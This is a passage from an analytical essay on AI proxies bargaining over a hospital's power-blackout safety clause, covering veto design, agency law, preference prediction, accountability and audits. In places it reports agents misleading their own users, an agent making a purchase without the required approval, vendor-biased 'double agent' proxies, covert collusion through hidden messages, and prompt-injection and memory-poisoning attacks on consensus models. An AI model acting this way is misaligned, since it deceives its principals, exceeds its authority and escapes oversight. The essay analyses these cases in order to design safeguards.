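Approval before commitment is the safest of these for a single important clause, but it works badly if the proxy asks too often. With 20 offers on each of 40 clauses, the board would get 800 requests. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes how users tire of such requests, start approving them without thinking, and eventually give the agent broad permissions so that it will stop asking. The board also depends on the proxy's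 account of the deal, and some of the agents that Pan and colleagues tested misled their own users.

Ratification takes less of the board's time, since the proxy can finish the whole package first. But the operator may start training its controller before the board has looked at the deal.

Limited authority is easy to set up and works however fast the bargaining moves. A floor of x = 0.3 guarantees the hospital a utility of at least 0.3, whatever the proxy gets wrong. It doesn't help with this dispute, because 1/3 is above the floor. It also leaves the operator unsure whether the proxy may sign, and if the hospital reveals the floor to reassure the operator, it invites an offer of exactly 0.3.

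Bucci and colleagues suggest that a computer system receiving a request should require proof that somebody authorised it, not just the requester's identity. A neutral record keeper could hold the hospital's floor and confirm that a finished deal lies within the mandate. The record keeper should answer only once, because an operator that could keep checking different limits would soon find the floor.

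### How a veto turns offers into free information

An unrestricted veto, which looks like the natural safeguard for the hospital, also lets the hospital find out how much the operator will concede.

Suppose again that the operator could carry on with human dispatchers and values that at 0.2. It will then accept any limit up to x = 0.8, and the Nash solution is x = 0.4, a limit of about 1.6%. The hospital doesn't know about the 0.2. Its proxy offers x = 0.5, and the operator's proxy accepts.

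If that acceptance were binding, the negotiation would end there. With a free veto, the board can reject the deal and send its proxy back to offer 0.75. The operator accepts again, the board rejects again, and the proxy offers 0.875, which the operator refuses. After two more offers, the hospital knows that the highest offer the operator will accept is between about 0.78 and 0.81. It offers 0.78 and signs. The limit is about 0.28%.

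A solver would make this even easier. If the hospital reports a utility of x and the operator's fallback is worth d, the Nash solution is x = (1 − d)/2. A hospital that knows the rest of the operator's utility function can calculate from a result of 0.4 that d = 0.2. It can then veto the result, report x^9 instead of x, and get x = 0.72 from the next run. The final review in the Open Agency Architecture would have the same weakness if a rejected proposal led to another round with new preferences.

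If the operator expects the hospital to reject whatever it accepts, the operator's proxy will start refusing offers that it should take, and the two parties may miss a deal that both would have preferred to no deal.

The hospital can still keep a right to walk away, provided that using it carries a penalty. If a veto barred further bargaining on that clause for a year, the board would be choosing between 2.15% and no controller, rather than between 2.15% and a better-informed second attempt. The rule could exempt proven misreadings, as long as the parties correct only the error when they bargain again.

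### What the law asks of human agents

People have long sent others to bargain for them, and the law of agency has rules for what happens when the agent gets it wrong. The rules below come from US common law, and other legal systems differ in the details.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of a boss who asks an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion may regret doing so, but is still bound by the agent's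 reasonable choices.

On that approach, a human negotiator with a floor of 0.3 would have had authority to accept 1/3, even after misjudging how the hospital felt about gambles. The hospital would be bound by its deal with the operator but might have a claim against the negotiator for carelessness, so the law can protect both sides. A proxy has no money, so the hospital's claim would have to be against whoever built or ran it.

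Suppose the floor had been 0.4, so that the proxy exceeded its actual authority. Apparent authority might still bind the hospital. It exists when the other party reasonably believes that the agent may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The operator has a good argument that the hospital is bound if the hospital said its proxy could settle the blackout limit and did not disclose the floor, but not if the hospital said that the board must sign every agreement.

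The hospital could also ratify a deal that its proxy had no authority to make. It would generally need to know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so it couldn't keep the concession it won on short power cuts and reject the limit on long ones. The operator can usually withdraw until the hospital ratifies. Conduct can also count as ratification, so a board that starts using a discount from the deal may have accepted the rest.

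The principal keeps a right of control throughout. It can give new instructions or end the agent's authority, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already validly agreed. Under this rule, the hospital that changed its mind can instruct its proxy differently from now on.

Desai and Riedl explain that the law doesn't let principals keep their agents' profitable deals and disown the rest, because then nobody could safely deal with an agent. Giving people an unrestricted veto over their proxies' agreements creates the same problem.

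However, they don't want courts to treat AI systems as legal agents. Agency requires consent from both sides, which software can't give, and it disciplines agents with penalties that don't deter software. They also worry that companies would use the label to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar when its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

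Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms that developers should prevent, such as disloyalty. In their example, a user gives an agent a budget of $450 for a record player. The agent buys one for $350 and ignores an identical one for $300 because the agent's developer earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The agent has followed its instructions but has been disloyal to the user. A hospital should ask whether its proxy could be disloyal in the same way if the proxy's vendor also works for grid operators.

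They also propose that an agent explain what it is about to do, and why, before doing anything irreversible. This would help directly with the blackout dispute. The proxy might tell the board that it was going to accept 2.15% because the hospital had considered a guaranteed 3.2% as good as the coin toss. If the board had actually said 1%, it could correct the error before anyone signed.

Desai and Riedl acknowledge that the explanation might not match what produced the decision. Agents also don't always stop to explain before they act. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before taking any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking the journalist using it, who found out from the credit card company.

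I think treating software as a legal person is dangerous. But the hospital and the operator can use the helpful parts of agency law without waiting for a court. Before the bargaining starts, they can sign a contract specifying what each proxy may accept, how the other side can check this, and how long each side has to object.

### Stopping an unauthorised commitment

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes a system for business negotiations in which a person (the principal) sends a language model (the delegate) to deal with suppliers or job candidates. The system tries to catch bad commitments before the other side receives them.

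Before it can start bargaining, the delegate must collect a set share, typically 70%, of the facts the developer has listed as necessary. If it has four of six facts, or 67%, it must ask another question.

Once bargaining starts, a separate check examines each draft message for binding language and for terms beyond the delegate's authority. The system replaces "we commit to" with tentative wording and asks for approval. If the other side wants terms outside the limits, the system pauses and asks the principal to decide, giving a summary of the situation, the limit at risk, and the options with their drawbacks. It logs each step.

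In one worked example, a hiring manager allows the delegate to discuss salaries from $80,000 to $100,000. A candidate asks for $105,000. The delegate can neither accept nor refuse, so it asks the manager whether to offer $100,000, seek a bigger budget or look for someone else.

The design would stop the hospital's proxy from signing at x = 1/3 without approval, because an acceptance is a binding statement. But it wouldn't detect that the proxy had used the wrong curve. The limit is inside the mandate, so the summary would describe a permitted deal, and the board would have to notice the error itself. The summary should therefore include the answers behind the proxy's position.

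Zhao and Li have not tested the system, which they call a "conceptual blueprint", and leave large-scale trials for later. It handles only two parties. Its protection depends on recognising binding language, and they note that such filters can miss a paraphrase. Their measure of how much the delegate knows never goes down, so an outdated fact still counts. For a safety specification, it would be simpler to treat every free-text message as non-binding and accept commitments only through a signed form.

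### Could the proxy know better?

In the fourth case, the proxy's defenders could say that a good representative serves the hospital's real interests, even when the board is confused about them.

Full-information theories in philosophy seem to support this. According to these theories, a person's good depends on what a better-informed version of her would wish for her, one who understood her circumstances completely and could imagine the different lives open to her. Norlin (1995), in a review of an article by Connie Rosati, calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor". The theory explains why getting what we ask for can be bad for us. Suppose the board insists on 1% because it thinks the generators last six hours, but the maintenance records show that they last two days. The board may be giving up other protections to get a limit it wouldn't want if it knew the facts.

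Rosati objected that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* explains her view that the judgments of our fully informed selves have no authority over us. The theory she objects to identifies a person with her current motives, but a person may have ideals that conflict with those motives. For example, a hospital may have cut corners for years and now want to become an institution that doesn't. A proxy that learned from its past spending would bargain according to the hospital's old habits. Beaulieu defends the theory by counting a person's ideals among her motives. In practice, a developer would then have to ask stakeholders about their ideals as well as study their past choices.

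The debate over whether people are better off when their informed preferences are satisfied is still open. Fumagalli (2025) offers a qualified defence of this view in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*.

A developer building an ideal advisor would also have to decide what makes it ideal. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists several possibilities, including access to all relevant information, a vivid sense of what the facts are like, a long process of reflection or negotiation, and the removal of biases. These could easily lead to different limits. A board that had read every maintenance record might accept 2.15%, but after spending a night in an intensive care unit without power, it might insist on 0.3%. If the developer chooses the procedure, it replaces the hospital's judgement with its own.

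Even if we had the right theory, the proxy might apply it badly. Current digital twins have trouble predicting how a particular person will answer an ordinary survey question. Predicting what that person would say with perfect information is probably harder, and we would have no way to check the prediction.

### When the principal cannot answer

Doctors face a version of this problem when they cannot ask the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

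Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics replied that this wouldn't respect the patient as an individual. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers.

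Proponents' best argument for using a model to predict a patient's choice is that the alternatives are so poor that even a model far from perfect could help. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives and other surrogates identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance. Many surrogates find the responsibility very distressing, and some patients have nobody to speak for them.

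In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend the proposed Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4) against critics and point to an early prototype that used machine-learning methods other than those proposed for the P4. The prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers considered as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of those developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier published a critique of the P4.

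I think Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes the strongest case against using a model to predict a patient's wishes. If the patient's records show what she wanted, the family can read them, and the model only adds noise. It may also lose important context, such as whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago she said it. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and presents the result as hers. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show the family her own words, with their dates and sources.

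This argument may be too simple, because sometimes a preference can be inferred only from many pieces of evidence, none of which states it. The hospital never says "our utility is x^0.5", but its answers to 30 gambles might imply it. A solver needs that kind of inference, and a search tool can't provide it. In a dispute, though, the board needs dated quotations to check the proxy's work.

Critics also worry that a confident prediction may put pressure on the people around the patient. A daughter who disagrees with the model may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors, and that using the P4 should normally be optional. They would keep humans responsible for the final decision.

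### What changes when the principal can speak

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about medical decisions for children, separates two parts of the standard that surrogates follow for adults. The first is a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she could. The second is a moral claim that others ought to follow the answer. Adults who can decide for themselves don't need a surrogate, and their own wishes guide their care.

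If the hospital's board can answer, nobody needs a prediction of its answer. The moral case for respecting the prediction is also much weaker, because the prediction deserved respect only as a substitute for the board's own decision.

In the P4 debate, Earp and colleagues say that the model should follow a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because her fear of needles would have led her to refuse an injection. That seems sensible, but if she were awake and able to decide, they would have to talk to her. They couldn't inject her against her will just because a model predicted that her deeper values favoured it.

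The disagreement over who decides is partly about what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German doctors, contrasts autonomy as sovereignty, which means making the decision oneself, with autonomy as authenticity, which means that decisions fit one's preferences. A good prediction of those preferences can help with authenticity, but even a perfect one can't provide sovereignty. Someone who understands autonomy as authenticity might let the proxy resist when the board acts out of character.

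The best argument for letting the proxy do so is that the hospital might want it to. The day after a blackout, a panicked board might demand 0.1% at any price and regret it a month later. The hospital could decide in advance that its proxy should wait 14 days before acting on any instruction that departs sharply from earlier ones. The delay would be legitimate because the hospital chose it, and the board could still insist after the 14 days.

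Without such an instruction, the proxy should tell the board what it has found. If the maintenance records show that the generators last two days, the board can read them and may then accept 2.15%. If it still wants 1%, it can explain why, which an unconscious patient can't do. It may not trust the records, or it may care about something that the proxy missed.

If an offer expires while the board is unavailable, such as at three in the morning, the proxy may have to rely on its prediction. It should then be able to accept the offer provisionally, within its mandate, until the board can respond.

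### A procedure for disputes

The following procedure is a synthesis of the rules above. Nobody appears to have tested it, and the time limits are only suggestions.

1. **Before the bargaining,** the hospital signs a mandate that lists the clauses the proxy may negotiate, its floor for each one, who may object, and when the mandate expires. A neutral record keeper stores it with the hospital's original answers and the utility function the developer fitted to them. The operator does the same.
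2. **When the proxies reach a provisional deal,** the record keeper checks it once against both mandates and reports only whether it is valid. The board gets the limit in plain terms (a 2.15% limit allows about one long blackout every 47 years) and the dated answers that support it.
3. **Within 14 days,** the board signs, objects or withdraws. It needs no reason to withdraw, but this closes the bargaining on that clause for a year and leaves the disagreement outcome in place. Silence counts as withdrawal, since so few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents that silence can't safely count as consent.
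4. **If the board objects,** an arbiter whom both sides accepted in advance compares its old answers with the proxy's curve and log. The arbiter asks a few of the questions again on two different days, then decides which of the four cases applies. The arbiter has no say over what the blackout limit should be.
5. **If the proxy misread or overruled the hospital,** the developer corrects the curve and the parties bargain again with everything else unchanged. They do the same if the hospital had recorded a change of mind before it saw the deal. Otherwise the board has to sign or withdraw.
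6. **If an error comes to light after signing,** the hospital can reopen the clause but must cover what the operator reasonably spent because of the deal. It may then have a claim against the proxy's vendor. If patients are in danger, the operator should go back to human dispatchers while the parties argue about money, so it must not have dismissed them all.

The arbiter would also need every offer, the explanation the board received, and the versions of the language model and world model in use at the time. Bucci and colleagues add that ordinary logs record who did what but often omit who authorized it. The record should therefore show who at the hospital granted each power, when, and whether anyone withdrew it. Bucci and colleagues also recommend that a delegate have its own credentials, which its principal can revoke separately. If the proxy signed with the board's key, nobody could tell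 later which of them had accepted the 2.15%.

The operator should never see most of this material, because knowing the hospital's floor and utility function would help it as much in the next negotiation as in this one. The operator needs only the arbiter's finding and enough of the reasoning to challenge it. The hospital must not be able to edit its original answers, because it could then claim that its proxy had misread them whenever it regretted a deal.

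## Who is accountable when proxies bargain at scale?

Suppose the 20,000 households on the hospital's network also send proxies to the bargain. The proxies accept a blackout limit of 2% instead of 1%, and a regulator writes that limit into the specification. Three years later the power fails for a day, and a man whose wife depends on a ventilator at home wants to know who agreed to the 2% limit.

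The hospital's board says it relied on its proxy. The proxy's vendor says the hospital's answers were ambiguous. The company that ran the bargaining says it applied the rule everyone had accepted, and the regulator says the stakeholders had reached an agreement. All four statements may be true. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that when officials rely on simulated populations, the developer, the commissioning party and the policymaker similarly blame one another, and the people affected can't find out who made the decision.

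A contract between the hospital and the operator can settle what happens when the hospital disowns its proxy's deal, but it doesn't help the man with the ventilator, who isn't a party to it.

### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

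This definition is narrower than everyday usage. Publishing every offer the proxies made would provide transparency, which helps a forum but doesn't create one. Consulting people before a decision is participation, which doesn't oblige anyone to answer for the result. A system could therefore include 20,000 proxies, publish all their messages and still have no accountability.

A proxy can report what it did and answer questions at any hour. But penalties don't deter software, so a person or organisation with something to lose has to be accountable for what the proxy does.

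The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated accountability from authorisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, authorisation is how a representative gets the standing to act for others. Accountability is the ability of those represented to punish the representative, or the representative's responsiveness to them. Neither guarantees good representation. The hospital could properly authorise a proxy that then makes a bad deal, and replacing the proxy afterwards would not improve that deal.

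The same entry describes Jane Mansbridge's two models for holding representatives accountable. People can monitor and punish a representative whose interests differ from theirs, or they can select one who already shares their aims and then mainly ask for explanations. Selection suits an AI proxy because testing it beforehand is more useful than punishing it later. Punishment still matters for the vendor because the vendor has its own interests.

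### Who answers for the limit?

Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the responsible person "the problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as responsible for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate, but it requires someone to work out who contributed what.

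For the 2% limit, the responsibilities could look like this:

| Who | What they should have to explain | Who can question them | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital board | Why it gave the proxy its mandate and accepted the deal | Patients, staff, health regulator | Dismissal, legal claims |
| Proxy vendor | How it built and tested the proxy, and who else pays it | Hospital, households, auditor, courts | Damages, lost contracts |
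| Company running the bargaining | How it applied the rule and protected the inputs | All parties, auditor | Damages, replacement |
| Regulator adopting the specification | Why 2% was acceptable for everyone on the network | Parliament, courts, public | Reversal of the decision, loss of office |

The regulator should be accountable first, and for the whole decision, because it could have refused the limit and has a duty to everyone on the network, including people who sent no proxy. It can then pursue the vendor if the vendor's mistake caused the problem. The man with the ventilator would have one place to take his question, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate the other parties.

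Ordinary households can ask questions, but they don't have to answer for the limit themselves. A household that sends a proxy is more like a voter than an official, and voters don't have to justify their preferences.

Naming a responsible body also matters legally. Luo and colleagues point out that US remedies for discriminatory policies depend on a traceable decision by an identifiable actor. If a limit puts most of the risk on one district and nobody can say who set it, residents may have no decision to challenge.

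### The case for letting everyone bargain

Supporters of bargaining at scale first point to people who currently have no say. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and its neighbours could strike a deal without regulation. In practice, it takes too much of both to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result, so governments impose blunt rules, which organised interests learn to exploit.

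Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost. An agent with information about its owner's circumstances could bargain over harms too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

This could help with the deal in which the operator buys the hospital new generators in return for a 5% limit. Each household would expect 0.04 more long blackouts a year than under a 1% limit. If a long blackout costs a household £500, the higher limit would cost each household an average of £20 a year, or £400,000 in total for all 20,000 households. No household would hire a negotiator over £20, but the households' proxies could make the operator take the £400,000 into account.

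Krier also thinks this would improve accountability. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access. To keep rich people from simply buying better agents, governments could provide basic ones, much as they provide public defenders, or issue "agent vouchers".

ARIA is funding some of the necessary infrastructure through its *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million for tools that let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (Obadia, 2026), describes how an agent would turn its user's vague wishes into a formal policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, and choose a secure way to carry it out. It would then report back in a form the user could inspect and verify. From early 2027, agents will run small businesses in a test arena while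 other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses.

These tools could prove that a proxy followed the agreed procedure, but not that it pursued what the household wanted. Obadia treats coordination as separate from alignment and hopes to make progress on coordination even with "misaligned" agents. ARIA has told applicants that this is "not an AI safety programme".

Proxies might also represent minority views within an organisation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes agents that use legislative records to represent Swiss members of parliament. The agents from each party wrote joint statements on proposals facing a popular vote. These statements covered more of the party's factions than its press release did on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, and on 7 of 11 for the Swiss People's Party. The agents judged the coverage, and parties write press releases partly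 to look united, so this is weak evidence that the statements were more faithful. But a hospital's official position could similarly leave out the views of its intensive care staff.

### Where Krier draws the line

Before anyone can bargain, someone has to decide who starts with which rights. If the households are entitled to a 1% limit, the operator has to pay them to relax it. If the operator is entitled to a 5% limit, the households have to pay to tighten it, and poorer households can offer less. Krier accepts that assigning these rights is a political choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic institutions.

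Payment also works poorly when risks are unequal. To discourage people from demanding absurd sums, Krier suggests that residents privately state the least they would accept and all receive a common price. Suppose most households would accept £20 a year, but the family with the ventilator would accept no less than £50,000. A common payment of £20 leaves that family badly exposed, while paying everyone £50,000 would cost £1 billion a year. A hard limit that protects the family seems better than either payment.

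Krier excludes catastrophic risks from the market. The state has to forbid acts that could cause a pandemic, for example, and Krier does not want everyone's agents "micromanaging nuclear safety protocols". The essay therefore supports using proxies to bargain over a local blackout limit much more than over a specification meant to prevent a global catastrophe. In the second case, proxies might still tell the state what people fear, but a deal between them shouldn't set the limit.

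### A prediction does not give permission

Suppose 6,000 of the 20,000 households set up proxies, and a developer uses their data to predict the preferences of the other 14,000. Even if the predictions are good, the regulator would be wrong to announce that 20,000 households accepted the limit. The proxies of 6,000 households accepted it, and a model predicted that some or all of the others would.

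The predictions can still be useful as a kind of survey, but counting them as consent is a problem. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that unelected representatives may lack both authorisation beforehand and accountability afterwards. The same would apply to the proxies, since the 14,000 households never appointed them and might not know they exist.

One reply is that unelected groups already speak for people who never chose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts charities and other non-governmental organisations among today's political representatives. Small children and future residents can't authorise anyone. If the bargain includes only people who signed up, the others may have nobody to raise their concerns.

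A proxy without permission could therefore be allowed to object on someone's behalf but not to consent. If it predicts that a family with a ventilator would object, the negotiators have to answer the objection, but a prediction that the family would accept shouldn't count as acceptance. A mistaken objection takes the negotiators some time to answer, whereas the family could lose its protection if its consent is wrongly recorded.

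### What people miss when proxies take their place

In a good public discussion, people hear evidence and arguments they hadn't considered, and some change their minds. A household that sends a proxy may never hear from the family with the ventilator. Even if the proxy represents the household's view perfectly, the household misses a discussion that might have changed that view.

The proxies may not learn much from each other either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had agents playing Korean citizens discuss policy questions in groups of six, and compared this with a version in which each agent could see only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six language models tested, the groups' final positions were, on average, nearly the same in both versions. Groups of GPT-6-sol agents in which nobody changed sides also scored at least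 as well on respect, justification and responsiveness to others as groups in which many did. A transcript that seems thoughtful is therefore poor evidence that the agents were open to persuasion.

Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a South Korean citizens' panel that considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from survey records of real respondents.

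Before the agents read anything about the issue, their support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the simulated discussions, a majority of agents favored stopping construction, whichever of the six models was used. The real panel wanted to finish the reactors, but an official who saw only the simulation would have thought the public opposed them.

Each agent was given only five facts about its respondent, such as age and party, and the models ran without extended reasoning. Proxies built from long interviews might do better, but the official could not tell without comparing them with a human panel.

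### Conditions for simulating people

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulated people in policy: officials shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, shouldn't simulate people without their participation, and shouldn't use simulations without accountability.

They distinguish between asking people to comment on finished results and letting them help choose the scenarios, assumptions and measures of success. Helping with those choices gives people some control over the question. If the modellers count only blackouts of four hours or more, residents can comment on the limit but cannot vote against shorter cuts every night.

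The historical data used to simulate marginalised groups may also reflect past discrimination. For example, if residents of a poor district stopped reporting power cuts because nobody responded, their records could make them look tolerant of blackouts. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Luo and colleagues propose checking the model against what the community itself reports.

They also warn that a simulation can gain authority once it enters the official record, even if its makers call it provisional. A "preliminary" limit of 2% could easily become the starting point for the next specification.

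One reply is that a personal proxy differs from the simulations critics object to. Someone who answers an interview, corrects the proxy and can withdraw it participates more than someone whose data a modeller collected without asking. This reply holds for the 6,000 households that signed up, provided they also had some say over the agenda, but it doesn't apply to the other 14,000.

Another reply comes from *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), which describes a simulation of a large campus gathering, developed with emergency planners. The planners distrusted it at first but came to trust it after repeated rounds of design and checking. The simulation grew to 13,000 agents, and the planners used it to inform volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans, not to forecast what people would do.

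Proxies could similarly suggest clauses missing from a safety specification or find groups that a draft would harm. People could then check each suggestion on its merits. Jang and colleagues also see more promise in using agents to bring out arguments than to predict opinion, though they had no benchmark for testing whether the arguments reflected those of real people.

Supporters can also point out that the alternative to 20,000 proxies is often a public meeting that 30 people attend. But attending takes effort, and a reader of Krier's essay commented that overcoming such friction can show how much someone cares. Thirty people who give up an evening to oppose a 2% limit probably care about it. If objecting through a proxy takes no effort, 3,000 objections may reveal much less about how strongly people feel.

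### When the vendor has a stake

A proxy's vendor may also sell services to the grid operator. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses AI agents that act as "double agents", appearing to serve the user while favouring someone else. Stocker and Lehr call the hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals", which could include the vendor, the company that trained the underlying model, or an advertiser.

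The favouritism could be too slight for any one household to detect from its own experience. Suppose a vendor adjusts its proxies so that the agreed strictness falls from x = 0.50 to x = 0.48, which raises the blackout limit from 1% to about 1.1%. Across 20,000 households, that allows an average of 19 more household blackouts a year. Each household would expect about one additional blackout in a thousand years.

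Krier expects competition to solve much of the problem, because users will abandon agents that don't serve them. But this only works if users can tell when an agent is serving them badly, and most people with the weaker agent in *Project Deal* couldn't. Stocker and Lehr add that less skilled users are especially exposed because they can do little to customise an agent. An agent that serves its user well also earns more trust, and can do more damage if it later serves someone else.

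Public funding wouldn't automatically make proxies loyal, because a government that paid for every household's proxy might also want the new grid controller to go ahead.

Even a loyal, accurate proxy can also harm its principal. Luo and colleagues warn that the same model of a population can help officials serve that population or exploit it. If the operator obtained copies of the households' proxies, it could privately test thousands of offers on them, then make the least generous offer the households would accept. The households would need to protect their proxies as carefully as their negotiating limits.

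Secure communication can also create problems. Obadia's thesis lists hidden messages, which conceal the true nature of an interaction from oversight, among the abilities that could give AI agents an advantage over people. Two vendors' proxies bargaining over safety could use such messages to collude while their logs looked normal. Restricting binding offers to a simple form with a few numbers would leave less room for hidden messages.

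### When one input changes the result

A participant can also attack the process directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested language models that combined several people's opinions into a consensus statement. The researchers replaced one opinion with text designed to manipulate the model, for example by telling it to ignore the other participants. This single input could change the statement's position, especially when the group was closely divided.

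Defences reduced the problem substantially. They included removing suspicious text, converting each opinion into a stance with a short list of reasons, and training the model to count the stances before writing. The thesis warns that better detectors may also encourage more sophisticated attacks.

Counting helps because it limits one participant's influence, whereas in a written discussion a single successful command could override everyone else. If the bargaining system takes the median of 20,000 preferred limits, one household can barely move it, however extreme its report. Even many fake households may have only a modest effect. If the real households' preferences follow a bell curve around x = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, adding 1,000 fake households that all report x = 0 would change the median limit from 1% to about 1.04%.

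An attacker might have even more success by changing a proxy's memory. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. Between 81% and 93% switched sides, depending on the model, when the argument appeared to be their own earlier statement. Fewer switched when it seemed to come from another participant than when it had no named source. The bargaining system therefore has to protect a proxy's record of its past statements as well as filter incoming messages.

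### What people find when they pool their checks

Suppose 2% of a proxy's acts misrepresent its principal. Someone who checks 20 acts at random has a 67% chance of finding no errors (0.98^20). They would have to check 149 acts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If 10,000 people check one act each, they should find about 200 errors, usually between 172 and 228. This gives them a good estimate of the error rate with little work from each person.

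The pooled results can also show whether the errors tend to favour one side. If errors were equally likely to favour the operator or the households, about 100 of the 200 should favour the operator, give or take 14. If 150 do, chance is a very poor explanation. An auditor still has to find out whether the vendor intended the bias or it arose unintentionally in training.

An auditor can compare vendors in the same way. Suppose two vendors serve 5,000 households each, and the checks find 70 errors for one and 130 for the other. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is probably real. The vendors may serve different kinds of households, though, so an auditor would want to compare similar households.

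One check per person can't show how the errors are distributed. If 10,000 people each check one act and find about 200 errors, every proxy could be wrong 2% of the time, or 200 proxies could always be wrong and the rest never. If each person checks two acts, about four people should find two errors in the first case, and about 200 in the second. The second check matters because those 200 proxies could all represent households with unusual medical needs.

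People also make mistakes when they check. If they notice only half of the 200 real errors and wrongly object to 98 (1%) of the 9,800 accurate acts, they will report 198 errors. That total is close to the true 200, but half the real errors are missing and almost half the reports are wrong. An auditor can include some deliberately false examples in the checks to estimate how often people miss errors, then tell participants about them afterwards.

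Random checks also include few rare decisions. If each proxy makes 500 decisions and only one concerns ventilators, 10,000 random checks will include about 20 ventilator decisions. If 2% of ventilator decisions are wrong, those 20 checks will probably find no errors. An audit should therefore set aside some checks for the most serious clauses.

Few people may bother to check, given how rarely Habermolt users revised their agents' opinions. Auditors could pay a random sample of households to do it. Even a perfect audit of the proxies would not test the bargaining rule, since 20,000 faithful proxies could still agree to put most of the risk on one district.

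### Which safeguards would help?

The first safeguard is a record that links each clause to the preferences behind it. For the 2% limit, it should show who had a vote, what their proxies reported, how the system weighted them and which version of each model it used. Luo and colleagues would also record who commissioned the process, who chose the scenarios and who checked the results. With a solver, an auditor could rerun the calculation without the hospital's preferences to see how much they affected the limit. This is harder with proxies that talk, because the conversation may differ between runs even with the same participants. The public version of the record should leave out individual households' answers, which could expose medical needs or help the operator bargain.

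A record only helps if someone competent examines it. Luo and colleagues say that the party commissioning a simulation shouldn't control its validation. If the operator pays for the bargaining, a regulator should choose the auditor, perhaps funding the audit through a levy on the operator. Bovens notes that audit bodies can often expose failures but not enforce remedies. The regulator should therefore have the power to suspend a clause and be required to respond publicly to the auditor's findings by a deadline.

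Vendors should have to disclose who else pays them, preserve old versions of their models and tell customers about errors they find. A vendor that works for the operator shouldn't supply the households' proxies. Disclosure won't reveal deliberate bias, so an auditor should also give several vendors the same set of invented households and compare the limits their proxies accept. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers publish reports on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and where it has failed. They haven't tested whether such reports work, and a report written by the vendor also needs an outside check.

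Human ratification would authorise the final text in a way that predictions can't. But even at an hour per household, reading the 40 clauses would take 20,000 households 20,000 hours in total, and many would sign without reading. In a single vote on the whole package, people could also miss one dangerous clause among 39 good ones. It would be better to ask people in plain language about the few limits that affect them most, and let the regulator take responsibility for the rest. A majority still shouldn't be able to vote away the protection of households with ventilators.

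The most informative safeguard may be to have a sample of people bargain over some of the same clauses as the proxies. The organisers should choose those clauses at random, so that vendors can't prepare for them, and keep the proxies' results secret until the people have finished. If people knew that the proxies had reached a limit of 2%, that figure could influence their discussion.

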